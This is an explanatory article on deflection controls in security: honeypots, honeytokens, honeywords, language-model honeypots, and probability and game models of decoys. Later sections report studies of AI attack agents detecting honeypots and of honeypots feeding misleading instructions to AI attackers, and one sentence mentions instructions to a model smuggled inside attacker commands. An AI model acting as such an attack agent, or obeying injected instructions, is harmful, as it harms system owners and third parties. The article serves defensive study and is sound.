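# Deflection controls in security: diverting attackers with decoys and outdated versions

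## What deflection controls are and how they differ from prevention and detection

A deflection control protects a computer system by drawing or sending an attacker somewhere else, usually to a decoy. A decoy is anything false that a defender places for an attacker to find, such as a machine, a file, a password, or an old version of a program. The protected system, which does the real work and holds the real data, is called the live system. If the control works, the attacker spends effort on the decoy and leaves the live system alone, at least for a while.

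Defenders were using decoys against attackers by the late 1980s. In *The Cuckoo's Egg* (1989), Clifford Stoll described filling a made-up user account with fake documents, which kept an intruder connected while he traced the connection (Han, Kheir and Balzarotti, 2019, *Deception Techniques In Computer Security*).

A security control is any measure an organisation takes to protect its information systems, such as software, a door lock or a password rule. Preventive controls stop an attack, and detective controls report one. A deflection control lets the attack continue but redirects it to a different target.

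### One stolen password

Suppose an intruder has bought a payroll clerk's password and wants the salary records on the company's payroll server. The intruder may be a person or an attack agent, which is a language model that uses tools to carry out an intrusion by itself.

The company could prevent this attack by requiring a one-time code from the clerk's phone as well as the password. The login would then fail and the salary records would be safe from this attempt, but the intruder would know it had failed and could move on to the next account.

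If the server doesn't require the code, the password alone gets the intruder onto the live server. A monitoring program, which is a detection control, flags the login because the clerk has never logged in from abroad at three in the morning, and it alerts the security team. The alert doesn't stop the copying, which continues until a person or another control cuts the connection.

Deflection could happen in two ways. The company may run a second payroll server, filled with invented salaries, near the real one, and the intruder may find it first while searching the network. Or a gateway may detect that the password is stolen and quietly connect the intruder to the false server. In both cases the break-in appears to succeed, and the intruder copies the invented salaries. The first method fails if the intruder goes straight to the real server, and the second fails if the gateway doesn't detect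 the stolen password.

The false payroll server is a honeypot, a decoy machine or service with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspect. Lance Spitzner, who wrote the first book on the subject, defined a honeypot as a resource whose "value lies in unauthorized or illicit use". A honeytoken is a planted credential, file or record whose use gives the intruder away. Han and colleagues credit the idea to Augusto Paes de Barros in 2003 and say that Spitzner then popularized it, with examples such as bogus social security numbers. In AI safety research, "honeypot" also means a test that tempts a laboratory's own model to misbehave.

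### How deflection became a category

Deflection has been a separate category of defence since at least 1995, when Lawrence Halme and Kenneth Bauer presented *AINT Misbehaving* at the *18th National Information Systems Security Conference* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They wrote that research over the previous fifteen years had focused mainly on detection, and they wanted to show what else a defender could do. They sorted the possibilities into six approaches and illustrated each with a pedestrian who does not want to lose a wallet.

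In their illustration, the pedestrian practises prevention by hiring bodyguards and staying out of bad neighbourhoods. Preemption means striking at likely attackers before they act, so the pedestrian supports vigilante patrols. Deterrence makes the attack look like more trouble than it is worth, so the pedestrian dresses down and walks an excitable chihuahua. For detection, the pedestrian uses a whistle to call the police. Countermeasures react to the theft automatically, like a mousetrap fixed to the wallet. For deflection, the pedestrian carries a spare wallet of cancelled credit cards and hands it to the mugger.

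Halme and Bauer separated countermeasures from detection because an alarm needs a human to respond, which can be too slow. They cited a then-recent attack, attributed to the hacker Kevin Mitnick, that was largely automated and took less than eight minutes. Deflection has an advantage over an alarm alone for the same reason, since a decoy that has caught an intruder's interest is already diverting them while the security team is still reading the alert.

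Halme and Bauer defined deflection as making an intruder believe that the intrusion has succeeded when the defender has in fact "attracted or shunted off" the intruder to a place where little harm can follow. Intruders are "attracted" by what the paper called lightning rod systems, or honey pots, which are tempting machines placed near valuable ones. The word "shunted" covers false systems to which a router or firewall sends the intruder. It also covers false accounts on the live machine, which cost less but depend on that machine's operating system to confine the intruder. Halme and Bauer cautioned that the spare wallet "probably only works for newbie muggers" and that a lightning rod relies on its purpose staying secret. Their paper is a classification and contains no measurements.

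Bait appears in three of Halme and Bauer's six categories. Deterrence includes dummy accounts and files that waste an intruder's time, deflection includes lightning rod accounts, and countermeasures include files and accounts with an alarm attached. The ideal example of an alarmed account is a default administrator account that still has its default password. An intruder could not tell these accounts apart from the outside, but Halme and Bauer sorted them by what happens after the intruder makes contact with them.

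A later scheme dropped the word "deflection" and kept the mixture. Almeshekah, Spafford and Atallah (2013), in *Improving Security using Deception*, arranged protective methods in four groups, roughly in the order in which an intruder would run into them:

- Denial and isolation keeps outsiders away from systems and data. Firewalls, access control and security patches belong here.
- Degradation and obfuscation slows down an intruder who has got in, and makes the data harder to find or use.
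- Negative information and deception plants false material.
- Attribution and counter-operations identifies attackers, raises their risk or does them damage.

The deception group has three aims. Leading attackers astray is deflection, and planting decoys to reveal intrusions and leaks is detection. The third aim, making attackers doubt what they steal, is neither, because it can work after the theft. Almeshekah and colleagues describe an exercise in which the attacking team obtained true information but discounted it because the defenders had planted false values that the attackers believed.

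Almeshekah and colleagues also explain why deception stayed on the margins for so long. Cryptographers hold to Kerckhoffs's principle that a system must remain safe even if the enemy obtains it. Many security engineers had turned this into a rule against "security through obscurity" and distrusted anything that worked by hiding or lying. Almeshekah and colleagues answer that obscurity does raise an attacker's workload, and that the principle only forbids depending on it. If a defence must still hold once the attacker knows about the decoys, the decoys cannot be the main defence. They accept this, writing that designers should include deception but should not regard it as a primary defence.

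### Decoys in the US control catalogue

NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), the catalogue of safeguards for US federal information systems, also includes deflection. Its control SC-26, "Decoys", asks organisations to include components designed to be attacked, for "detecting, deflecting, and analyzing" the attacks. The accompanying discussion says that decoys "attract adversaries and deflect attacks away from the operational systems". It adds that decoys need some isolation so that malicious code does not spread from them, and that an organisation may need to consult its lawyers before deploying one.

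SC-26 was titled "Honeypots" until Revision 5 of the catalogue, the 2020 edition, according to Open Security Architecture's *SC-26 Decoys*. The earlier text, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *SC-26 Honeypots*, already contained the same three verbs, so the control's purpose did not change with its name. The new text covers a wider range of decoys, giving honeypots as one example alongside honeynets (networks of honeypots) and deception nets. It also adds the sentence about isolation.

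A related NIST control, SC-30, "Concealment and Misdirection", has an optional extension under which an organisation gives out realistic but misleading information about its own security. One of NIST's examples is a deception net that imitates parts of the real system but uses out-of-date software configurations. Old software attracts attackers because they can match its version number to a known vulnerability in the public CVE catalogue and choose an attack that exploits it.

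SC-26 names three functions but doesn't define a measure for any of them. Tools that build on the catalogue are vague in the same way. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-26 Mappings* pairs the control with entries in ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' techniques, and marks it as one that "protects" against the exploitation of remote services, among other techniques. But a decoy doesn't fix any flaw in the live service, so it protects that service only if the attacker uses the exploit on the decoy instead, or if somebody acts on the alarm in time.

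### The alarm-off test

A decoy can belong to two categories because the categories describe effects, and one decoy can have several. The false payroll server records every visit, which is detection, and it occupies the visitor, which is deflection. People who must choose a single label for each technique end up separating nearly identical ones. Han and colleagues sorted published techniques by their goal, what the decoy imitates, the layer of the system where it sits and how defenders install it. Two early tools, HoneyD and the Deception ToolKit, both create fake network services to draw attackers to false targets. Han and colleagues classified them the same way in every respect except the goal, listing HoneyD under detection and the Deception ToolKit under prevention.

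A decoy deflects if it would still keep the attacker from the live system with the alarm switched off. If it would have no value without the alarm, it is a detection control, however deceptive it looks.

"Alarm" here means any notice to people or to other controls, not the mechanism that moves the attacker. A gateway has to recognise a stolen password before it can divert the connection, and it can still do this with the alarm switched off. A firewall would also pass the test, since it blocks traffic whether or not anybody is watching. Deflection differs from prevention in that the attack continues against something else.

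| Decoy | What happens with the alarm off | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted password that opens nothing | The intruder wastes one login attempt and carries on | Detection only |
| False file on the live server | The intruder is already on the live server, and reads a false file among real ones | Detection only |
| Honeypot on the same network as the live server | The intruder may attack it first or may pass it by | Deflection some of the time |
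| Planted password that opens a honeypot | An intruder who uses it lands on a false machine | Deflection for as long as the intruder stays |
| Gateway that sends recognised intruders to an isolated copy | A recognised intruder gets no connection to the live server | Deflection |

The two planted passwords in the table may look identical to an intruder, but they belong to different categories because only one gives access to anything.

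When the alarms are silent, whether a honeypot that merely sits near the live server still diverts an attacker depends on the attacker. Almeshekah and colleagues point out that an attacker after a specific target has little reason to touch other bait, and that honeypots are largely useless against insiders who know about them. The test therefore often gives a frequency or a length of time instead of a yes or no. Han and colleagues repeat a complaint by Cormac Herley and Paul van Oorschot that security papers rest on statements nobody could disprove, such as "deception improves security." An experiment can improve on such claims by counting how many attackers reach the live system when the alarms are silent.

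A decoy that fails the test can still be useful. If its alert leads staff to disconnect an intruder within two minutes, it may well protect more than a honeypot that occupies the intruder for an hour before they move on. But that protection comes from the staff's response, so it disappears if nobody is on duty.

### Why most deception is detection

Most published deception techniques aim to detect attacks. Of the 52 that Han and colleagues classify by main goal, 33 aim at detection, 11 at mitigation (limiting the damage of an attack under way) and 8 at prevention, by which they mean confusing or distracting attackers before an attack. Their table has no category for deflection, and examples of it are split between mitigation and prevention.

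Whether a technique aims at detection depends largely on where its decoy sits. Of the 21 techniques that use false data, such as planted files, accounts and database records, 19 aim at detection. Of the 13 that work at the network level, with false machines, services or routes, only three do. This fits the alarm-off test, because a false file usually lies among real files, so an intruder who opens it has already reached them, whereas a false machine can catch an intruder who is still looking for the real one.

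These figures are a rough guide. The survey gave each publication a single label, so HoneyD is classed as detection even though it may also draw attackers away. Some of the 19 techniques outside detection only slow an attacker down, for instance by delaying a program's replies, and offer no alternative target. The survey also left out stand-alone honeypots that researchers run to observe attacks in general.

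Almeshekah and colleagues quote Verizon's data breach report for 2013, in which 66% of breaches had taken months or years to discover and traditional intrusion detection systems had caught only 5%. Ordinary monitoring has to separate odd but innocent behaviour from hostile behaviour, and it produces many false alarms. A decoy produces far fewer, because legitimate users have no reason to touch it.

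Vendors use that advantage to sell deception products, and Han and colleagues observe that some had even marketed deception as "zero-false-positive intrusion detection". That phrase describes the quality of an alarm, not where the attacker goes next. Their count covers research rather than the market, but some of the products they name are clearly detection tools. Canarytokens, an open-source tool, generates honeytokens such as documents and web addresses that send a message to their owner when somebody opens them. Without the message, an intruder would close the document and continue. Products that put a whole decoy machine behind a planted credential can do more than raise an alarm. How much more depends on how often attackers use the credential and how long they stay on the decoy.

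## How honeypots and planted credentials are built, placed and isolated

An attack on a honeypot goes through the same stages as an attack on a real machine. The attacker finds the machine, logs in, types commands and usually tries to fetch or send something over the internet. The defender has to make each stage convincing, record what happens and keep the attacker from using the honeypot to do harm.

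### One attack, from discovery to download

Cowrie is a free honeypot that imitates a Linux machine with remote login. It accepts connections over SSH, the standard protocol for running commands on a remote machine, and Telnet, an older protocol without encryption. Its maintainer, Oosterhof, describes how it works in *cowrie Documentation* (2026).

A honeypot on a public address usually gets visitors without any effort from the defender, because attackers run programs that scan internet addresses in bulk and note which ones answer. Most of these visitors only scan. Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of honeypots and language models, report a deployment in which simple scanning scripts made up 99.2% of all activity.

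Attackers who do go further start guessing passwords. The operator keeps a list of usernames and passwords that work, and an attacker who guesses a pair gets a command prompt. Cowrie, a Python program, produces the prompt and imitates a Linux system by reading each line, working out what a real machine would print and sending that back. Its fake file system is modelled on a Debian Linux installation, with contents for the few files that attackers most often open, such as the list of user accounts. Until October 2026, a freshly restarted Cowrie reported that the machine had been running for only a few seconds, which could reveal the deception. According to Cowrie's *Release Notes*, it now reports a start time between one and ninety days before the program actually started.

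Cowrie logs each event, records the session for staff to replay, and keeps a copy of the files that the attacker uploads or downloads. *A Virtual Honeypot Framework* (Provos, 2004) pointed out that encryption hampers tools that watch network traffic, but a honeypot can record every keystroke of an encrypted session. The honeypot is one end of the connection, so it receives the text unencrypted.

Once inside, the attacker may try to download a tool, such as a program for attacking other machines. Cowrie imitates the usual Linux download commands, but in its default mode it really downloads the file, because the defender wants a copy. This means the attacker can make the decoy send traffic to outside systems.

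### Containment and the Cowrie flaw

A honeypot accepts hostile input by design, so it needs containment, meaning limits on what an attacker can do from inside it. The honeypot Cowrie lacked one such limit until late 2025. *CVE-2025-34469 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, records that download commands in versions before 2.9.0 sent real web requests to any address an attacker supplied, with no cap on their number. An attacker could log in to a stranger's honeypot and use it to flood a third party with traffic, and the victim would see only the honeypot's address.

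OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1280* (2026), an advisory in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that attackers exploited the flaw. It credits researchers at Italy's National Research Council with the investigation and warns that operators may receive abuse complaints or have their addresses blocklisted. Cowrie 2.9.0 fixed the flaw by limiting the rate of outgoing requests. PyPI's *recent updates for cowrie* dates that release to 28 November 2025, about a month before the CVE entry appeared.

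The abused honeypots could still have passed the alarm-off test, since an attacker busy on a decoy is not attacking the operator's live system. The harm fell on somebody else, so a defender who counts only attacks on the live system would miss it.

Even with a rate limit, an attacker could direct requests at machines on the operator's own network that outsiders cannot reach. A July 2026 release of Cowrie blocks connections to addresses that are not publicly reachable. An August release also checks every redirect, because a permitted address can forward a request to a forbidden one. Other changes cap the size of downloads and session recordings so that an attacker cannot fill the disk.

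Blocking all outgoing traffic would be safer still, but the attacker's download would then fail, so the defender would get no copy of the tool and the attacker would have a reason to suspect a decoy.

### Low, medium and high interaction

Engineers grade honeypots by how much an attacker can do on them. More freedom makes a decoy more convincing and also more dangerous.

| Level | What the attacker reaches | Realism | Danger |
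|---|---|---|---|
| Low (Honeyd) | Imitated network services | Convinces scanners, but there is no system to explore | Small, since there is no operating system to take over |
| Medium (Cowrie's default mode) | An imitated command line and file system | Holds up until the attacker uses something that nobody has programmed | Moderate, since the program handles hostile input and may send traffic |
| High (Cowrie's proxy mode) | A real operating system, often on a virtual machine | Close to that of a live system | Large, since the attacker can take full control and attack other machines |

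A low-interaction honeypot such as Honeyd, the program that Provos's paper introduced, can imitate many machines using one computer. A company network usually has more addresses than machines. The company's router forwards traffic for the unused addresses to the computer running Honeyd, which answers as if a separate machine stood at each one. The operator chooses an operating system and a set of services for each address, and small scripts imitate the services. Scanning tools identify operating systems by slight differences in how they format network packets, so Honeyd rewrites each outgoing packet to match the chosen system.

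Provos tested the disguise with Nmap, a widely used scanning tool. He simulated each of the 600 distinct systems in Nmap's database. Nmap correctly identified 555, gave a list that included the right answer for 37 and failed on eight. The test favoured Honeyd, because its disguises came from the same database that Nmap used to recognise them. The results on scale are more impressive. A 1.1 GHz Pentium III, an ordinary processor at the time, could simulate thousands of machines. Processing a packet took about 0.022 milliseconds with a thousand simulated addresses and 0.032 milliseconds with 250,000.

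An attacker who breaks into one of Honeyd's services finds no computer behind it. Cowrie's proxy mode solves this problem by passing the session to a real system, or to one of a pool of virtual machines, and recording the traffic. Zhang and Thing (2021) warn in *Three Decades of Deception Techniques in Active Cyber Defense* that intruders may take over such a honeypot and use it to compromise other systems. Real systems also cost more to run and maintain. Provos suggested combining the two kinds of honeypot, with Honeyd covering thousands of addresses and passing only completed connections to a few high-interaction machines.

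### Where honeypots stand

Placement affects how many attackers a honeypot diverts and how much damage it can do. An isolated honeypot with no route to live systems is fairly safe for studying attackers, but Zhang and Thing note that attackers may easily identify and bypass it. Honeypots at the edge of a network can be the first systems outsiders reach and so warn of an attack, but they miss intruders who are already inside.

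Honeypots placed among live servers can divert an intruder who is searching the network. They are also the riskiest honeypots to have compromised, because an intruder who takes one over could then use it to reach the real servers nearby. The defender therefore has to allow connections into the honeypot while blocking connections from it to those servers.

Some defenders run fake services on the live server. These can detect and delay an attacker, but the attacker has already reached the machine the defender wanted to protect.

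### Honeytokens

Honeytokens cost much less than decoy machines and can go almost anywhere. Zhang and Thing's examples include cloud access keys in public code, false passwords in the hidden comments of a web page, invented database records, and documents that contact a server when opened. Their placement determines which attackers find them. A key in public code catches outsiders looking for leaked secrets, while a false database record catches somebody who already has access to the database. In one project they cite, attackers used Amazon cloud keys planted on the code-sharing site GitHub an average of thirty minutes after the keys appeared.

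Using a honeytoken is suspicious in itself, like contacting a honeypot, but some uses are stronger evidence than others. Somebody who logs in with a planted password must have found it and decided to try it. Opening a planted file is weaker evidence, since backup software and virus scanners open files too. One system in the survey plants false system files and needs a hidden interface to keep legitimate programs away from them.

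Most honeytokens only raise an alarm, but one that leads to a decoy, such as a planted password that opens a honeypot, also deflects the attacker. Zhang and Thing describe a second method, which uses fake form fields and files on a web server as honeytokens. When an attacker touches one, a module in the server redirects their traffic to a honeypot and reports that the attack has succeeded.

### Honeywords

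In *Honeywords* (2013), Juels and Rivest extended the planted password to every account on a system. Well-run systems store hashes instead of passwords. A hash is a scrambled value that is easy to calculate from a password but hard to turn back into one. A thief who steals the file of hashes can still guess likely passwords, hash each guess and look for a match, then log in as the user without arousing suspicion.

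Juels and Rivest proposed storing 20 hashes for each user, one for the real password and 19 for false ones, the honeywords. Nothing in the file marks the real one. A separate, well-protected server called the honeychecker holds only its position in the list, a number from 1 to 20. A login then works as follows:

1. The login system hashes the password that somebody has typed.
2. If the hash matches none of the user's 20, the system refuses the login, as it would for a typing error.
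3. If it matches the seventh, for instance, the system sends the user's identity and the number 7 to the honeychecker.
4. If the honeychecker has 7 on record for that user, the password is real. Otherwise somebody has typed a honeyword, and the honeychecker can raise an alarm.

Users know only their own password, so they are unlikely to type a honeyword. A thief who has cracked all 20 hashes must guess which password is real. If the honeywords look exactly as plausible as the real one, the thief has a 1/20 (5%) chance of guessing correctly and a 95% chance of setting off the alarm. With *k* stored passwords, the chance of guessing correctly is 1/*k*.

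That is the ideal case. If the real password is a pet's name and a year while the rest are random characters, the thief will spot it at once. Juels and Rivest measure a method by the highest success rate any attacker could achieve in picking out the real password, which they call ε (epsilon). A good method keeps ε close to 1/*k*. They argue that even poor honeywords may be enough to expose large-scale use of a stolen file. If the thief runs a 25% risk of an alarm at each account and the outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one alarm over ten accounts is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%.

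Honeywords protect only against stolen hash files. A user who types a password into a fake login page gives away the real one. A thief who obtains both the hash file and the honeychecker's numbers can ignore the honeywords, which leaves the system about as secure as it would be without them.

The operator's policy for handling honeyword logins determines whether the scheme deflects attackers. Juels and Rivest list several policies, including letting the login proceed on the live system while silently notifying an administrator (detection), shutting down the account (prevention), and letting the login proceed on a honeypot (deflection). Even with a honeypot, a thief who happens to choose the real password reaches the live account.

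### Honeypots with replies from a language model

Cowrie's standard mode can imitate only what somebody has programmed. A language model can write a plausible reply to almost any command without giving the attacker a real operating system to take over. Researchers therefore hoped to get the realism of a high-interaction honeypot with little of the danger.

The first such honeypots sent the model each command along with the whole session history. Bridges and colleagues find that later designs share a common architecture. A filter first examines each command, blocks scanners and answers simple commands with fixed replies. For other commands, one component tracks changes to the imaginary machine, such as new files, and another cuts the session history down to what is still relevant. The software combines this material with the new command in a prompt, and the model writes the reply.

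Much of this machinery exists to keep the replies consistent. Suppose an attacker creates a file, renames it and lists the folder. A real machine would read the answer from its disk, but the model has only the text in its prompt. If the history is missing or too long, the file may vanish or reappear under its old name. Models also make simpler mistakes, such as not recognising a command or getting the output format wrong. In one experiment in the survey, five computer science students judged more than 1,400 replies from GPT-3.5 and found only 52% convincing.

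Replacing GPT-3.5, an old model, with a better one would not remove every problem. A language model can write that a download has succeeded, but no request reaches the attacker's server, and an attacker who checks will notice. This limit also helps with containment, because a honeypot that sends no traffic cannot flood a third party the way Cowrie did.

A honeypot that uses a language model has containment problems of its own. Attackers can send commands in bulk to run up the defender's bill for the model, or put instructions to the model inside a command. The filter has to deal with both. Cowrie has an experimental language-model mode, which its developers strengthened in July 2026 against hostile input and runaway use.

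Language-model honeypots have shown modest gains on the open internet. In a three-week deployment that Bridges and colleagues describe, attackers typed an average of 5.83 commands per session on the best language-model honeypot and 2.96 on Cowrie, excluding scanning. They conclude that most automated scripts are too simple to justify a language model, while skilled people will recognize the simulation. They argue that these honeypots are best used against attack agents.

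### Honeyval's tests against attack agents

*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) tested language-model honeypots against attack agents, using 16 small backend web applications. Each agent received a description of the application and a goal, such as deleting a database table or changing an administrator's password. The honeypot's model received the same description and had to invent every reply. For comparison, the researchers also built simple honeypots with fixed rules.

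Two control tasks checked that the agents and the honeypots were competent. In the first, the agents attacked real, vulnerable versions of the applications and succeeded in 59% to 99% of attempts, depending on the agent. In the second, the honeypots had to answer ordinary requests correctly and passed 71% to 97.5% of the tests, depending on the model.

The agents sent an average of 78.5 requests to the language-model honeypots and 30.7 to the rule-based ones. They could also report a honeypot and leave, which they did in an average of 24% of runs against the language-model honeypots and far more often against the rule-based ones. The language models replied slowly, with median times ranging from 3.3 to 13.7 seconds, and agents repeatedly cited the delay as evidence of a decoy. In most pairings, the honeypot cost less to run than the agent attacking it.

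The decoy was the only target in these tests, so the number of requests shows how long an agent keeps working on a decoy it has reached, not how often a decoy would draw it away from a live system nearby. The attacking agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.

Vero and colleagues then tried to make the honeypots faster or cheaper. One change, history routing, sends the model earlier requests only when a separate check finds them relevant. Another reuses stored replies. They tested both changes with Gemini 3 Flash and with DiffusionGemma, a fast model they ran on their own hardware, against the Gemini CLI agent.

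| Honeypot | Detected by the agent | Ordinary tests passed | Reply time | Requests per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, full history | 38% | 97% | 2.5 s | 82.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, history routing | 66% | 61% | 8.8 s | 110.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, stored replies | 59% | 81% | 2.5 s | 77.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, full history | 50% | 89% | 0.6 s | 82.2 |
| DiffusionGemma, stored replies | 79% | 81% | 0.2 s | 78.8 |

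Gemini CLI also mistook many real applications for honeypots, so its detection rates are better for comparing designs than for measuring how detectable each one is. Stored replies made DiffusionGemma three times as fast, but the agent detected it much more often. History routing made the replies less accurate and easier to detect, yet it produced the longest sessions, perhaps because the agent needed more requests to resolve contradictory answers. A long session is therefore weak evidence that the agent mistook the decoy for a real application.

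Changes to the model's instructions brought similar trade-offs. When the researchers told the honeypots to convince attackers that the application could not be hacked, the average session grew from 78.5 to 101.9 requests, but detection rose from 24% to 45%. When they also told the honeypots to give misleading instructions to any attacker that seemed to be an AI, the average session shrank to 49.1 requests and detection reached 50%. The honeypots also put such instructions into their replies to ordinary test requests, and their pass rate on those tests fell from 84% to 62%.

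## How much protection decoys give: probability, delay and cost

A honeypot placed among live systems diverts an attacker only if the attacker tries it before a real machine. Basic probability is enough to calculate how often that happens and how much time the defender gains.

### Chance and delay

Suppose a network has *r* real hosts (a host is any machine on a network) and *d* decoys that look exactly like them. An attacker with no other information tries the hosts in random order. The chance that the first one is a decoy is

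*d* / (*r* + *d*)

and the average number of decoys the attacker meets before the first real host is

*d* / (*r* + 1)

The second formula follows from the order in which the attacker tries the hosts. The real hosts divide this order into *r* + 1 stretches, with one before the first real host, one between each neighbouring pair, and one after the last. Each decoy is equally likely to fall in any stretch, so on average *d* / (*r* + 1) decoys come before the first real host.

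With three real hosts and 27 decoys, the attacker starts on a decoy 90% of the time and meets 6.75 decoys on average before a real host. If each decoy takes ten minutes, the average delay is about 67 minutes.

The delay varies widely around that average. In 10% of attempts the attacker starts on a real host, so there is no delay and no warning. In 28% of attempts the attacker meets at most two decoys and reaches a real host within twenty minutes. If the first decoy raises an alarm and staff need half an hour to disconnect the intruder, they will be in time in about 72% of attempts. If nobody responds, the attacker still reaches a real host, but later.

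Ten minutes per decoy is an assumption, and the actual time depends on the decoy and the attacker. In the tests by Vero and colleagues, the average session ranged from 12 to 116 requests, depending on the pairing of honeypot and agent. The delay is longer for an attacker who needs one particular host and can't tell which it is. With one target and 27 decoys, the formula predicts that the attacker will try 13.5 decoys on average before reaching the target, which would take more than two hours at ten minutes each.

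*Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (Zhu, Anwar and colleagues, 2021) describes a fuller model of this kind, by Crouse and colleagues. The model calculates an attacker's success from the size of the network, the size of the deployment and the number of vulnerable machines. It also covers defenders who keep changing the network's addresses.

### Attackers who recognise decoys

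Decoys are rarely perfect copies of real hosts. Suppose the attacker rejects a share *s* of the decoys and, by mistake, a share *f* of the real hosts. The formulas still hold approximately if *d*(1 − *s*) replaces *d* and *r*(1 − *f*) replaces *r*.

Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis (2026) report in *Rouxii* that an attack agent identified 19% of honeypots with an ordinary prompt and 97% with a prompt that explained the telltale signs, while false alarms on the real service stayed at 0.7%. The table applies these rates, as realistic values, to the network of three real hosts and 27 decoys, assuming that the attacker rejects every host it identifies as a decoy and that checking takes no time.

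| Decoys rejected | Chance of attacking a decoy first | Decoys attacked before a real host | Average delay | Chance that an accepted host is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 6.75 | 67 minutes | 10% |
| 19% | 88% | 5.5 | 55 minutes | 12% |
| 97% | 21% | 0.2 | 2 minutes | 79% |

The 21% is slightly too high because the formula uses the average number of decoys the attacker doesn't reject. The actual number varies, and in 44% of attempts the attacker rejects all 27. Allowing for this variation lowers the chance of attacking a decoy first to about 17.5%.

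To make up for recognition by adding decoys, a defender would need almost 900 of them to restore the original 90% against an attacker who rejects 97% of decoys. A program such as Honeyd can imitate that many machines with few resources, but such simple decoys are easier to recognise. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to IP Address* says that decoys should outnumber real machines, but that each additional decoy leaves less memory and processor time for the others, and that attackers can recognise decoys by their limited functions. With fixed resources, raising *d* therefore tends to raise *s* as well.

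An attacker may also recognise a decoy and attack it anyway. The security company Horizon3 reports in its announcement for a *Proactive Security Virtual Summit* that AI models did this about 73% of the time. A recognition rate can therefore greatly overstate *s*.

### When an attack is worth trying

So far the attacker has always attacked something. An attacker who expects mostly decoys might decide that the network isn't worth the trouble. Let *q* be the chance that a host is real, *V* the gain from attacking a real host, *c* the cost of trying and *L* the further loss from hitting a decoy. Attacking is worthwhile when

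*qV* > *c* + (1 − *q*)*L*

The loss *L* can be more than wasted time. *Optimally Blending Honeypots into Production Networks* (2024) considers an attacker with a new attack that existing defences cannot block. If the attacker uses it on a honeypot, the defender sees the attack and can then recognise it elsewhere.

In the example network, *q* is 0.1. An attacker with *V* = 100, *c* = 5 and *L* = 10 has an expected gain of 10 and an expected cost of 5 + 9 = 14, so the attacker withdraws. If *c* falls to 0.5 and *L* to 1, the expected cost is 1.4 and the attack goes ahead.

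Rearranging the rule gives a break-even chance of (*c* + *L*) / (*V* + *L*), which is 13.6% for the first attacker and 1.5% for the second. With three real hosts, the defender needs more than 19 decoys to deter the first attacker and more than 199 to deter the second.

Decoys also deter less when attackers can recognize them. If the first attacker uses a check that rejects 19% of decoys, a host that passes has a 12% chance of being real, which is still below break-even. If the check rejects 97% of decoys, the chance is 79%, and attacking is clearly worthwhile.

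The defender benefits when attackers mistake real hosts for decoys. In *Defending Cyberspace with Fake Honeypots*, Rowe, Custy and Duong proposed making ordinary computers look like honeypots. They argued that attackers avoid honeypots because honeypots expose their methods and are poor bases for further attacks. In the model, this disguise raises *f*. It would scare away an attacker who fears honeypots, but would have little effect on one for whom *L* is close to zero.

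### Many cheap attackers at once

Attack agents lower *c* because they replace hours of skilled work with computing costs. They may also lower *L*, since an attacker whose agent uses a publicly known exploit from a rented machine has no secret method to lose. Both changes move the attacker towards the case in which 27 decoys deter nobody.

Agents can also work in parallel. Suppose ten agents each take a different host, spend ten minutes on any decoy and then move on to untried hosts. There is a 72% chance that at least one of the first ten hosts is real. The average delay before the first agent starts on a real host falls from 67 minutes to about three minutes, even though the agents recognise none of the decoys.

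A parallel attack also makes detection more reliable. Only three hosts are real, so at least seven of the ten agents begin on decoys, and the defender is certain to get an alarm. But because the attack removes most of the delay, the staff have almost no time to act on the alarm, though an automatic response would still have some value.

### Games in which both sides adapt

The attack rule takes the defender's choices as fixed, but in a signalling game both sides can adapt. One player, the sender, knows something that the other, the receiver, does not. The sender chooses a message, which may be false, and the receiver updates a belief about what the sender knows and then acts. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

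*A game theoretic investigation of deception in network security* (Carroll and Grosu, 2011) applied this to honeypots. The defender is the sender and can disguise a honeypot as a normal system or a normal system as a honeypot. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2017) explains that the game has no equilibrium in which appearances fully reveal which systems are honeypots, because the defender never wants to reveal this. In some equilibria, however, the defender reveals part of the truth.

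In that game, disguised systems never show signs of deception. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, added a chance that the attacker notices such signs. For example, honeypots are normally less busy than real systems. The defender can run a program that simulates activity, such as mouse movements, but the movements may follow an unnatural pattern.

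In their worked case, the attacker notices a disguise 90% of the time and wrongly suspects an honest system 30% of the time. Attacking a real system is worth 15 more to the attacker than withdrawing, while attacking a honeypot is worth 22 less. The attacker's best strategy then depends on how common honeypots are:

- Below 19% honeypots, the attacker attacks everything and ignores any signs of deception.
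- Between 19% and 67%, the attacker takes the signs into account.
- Above 67%, the attacker withdraws whatever the signs.

A system can be worth attacking even when a detector that catches 90% of honeypots flags it as suspicious. If 15 of 100 busy-looking systems are disguised honeypots, the attacker will suspect, on average, 13.5 of the honeypots and 25.5 of the real systems. About 65% of the suspicious systems are real, so attacking one has an expected gain of 9.8 and an expected loss of 7.6.

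Better detection by the attacker can help the defender. With 10% honeypots, the defender did best against the most accurate of the three detectors that Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu compared. An attacker with a poor detector attacks everything, but one with a good detector heeds its warnings and so sometimes backs away from a real system. This benefit depends on false alarms, so it would mostly disappear against an attacker who mistakes real systems for decoys only 0.7% of the time. With 40% honeypots, the defender did best against the least accurate detector.

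Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, assume that the defender can't adjust how busy the real hosts look, because those hosts have work to do. If a share γ (gamma) of the real hosts look busy and every honeypot does too, attacking every host remains the attacker's best choice as long as the share of honeypots is no higher than

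γ(*V* − *c*) / (γ(*V* − *c*) + *L* + *c*)

where *V* and *L* now refer to busy hosts. When all real hosts look busy, γ is 1 and this is the same break-even rule as before. When only half do, a busy host is more likely to be a honeypot, and the limit for the attacker with the higher costs falls from 86% honeypots to 76%. With three real hosts, ten decoys would then be enough instead of twenty.

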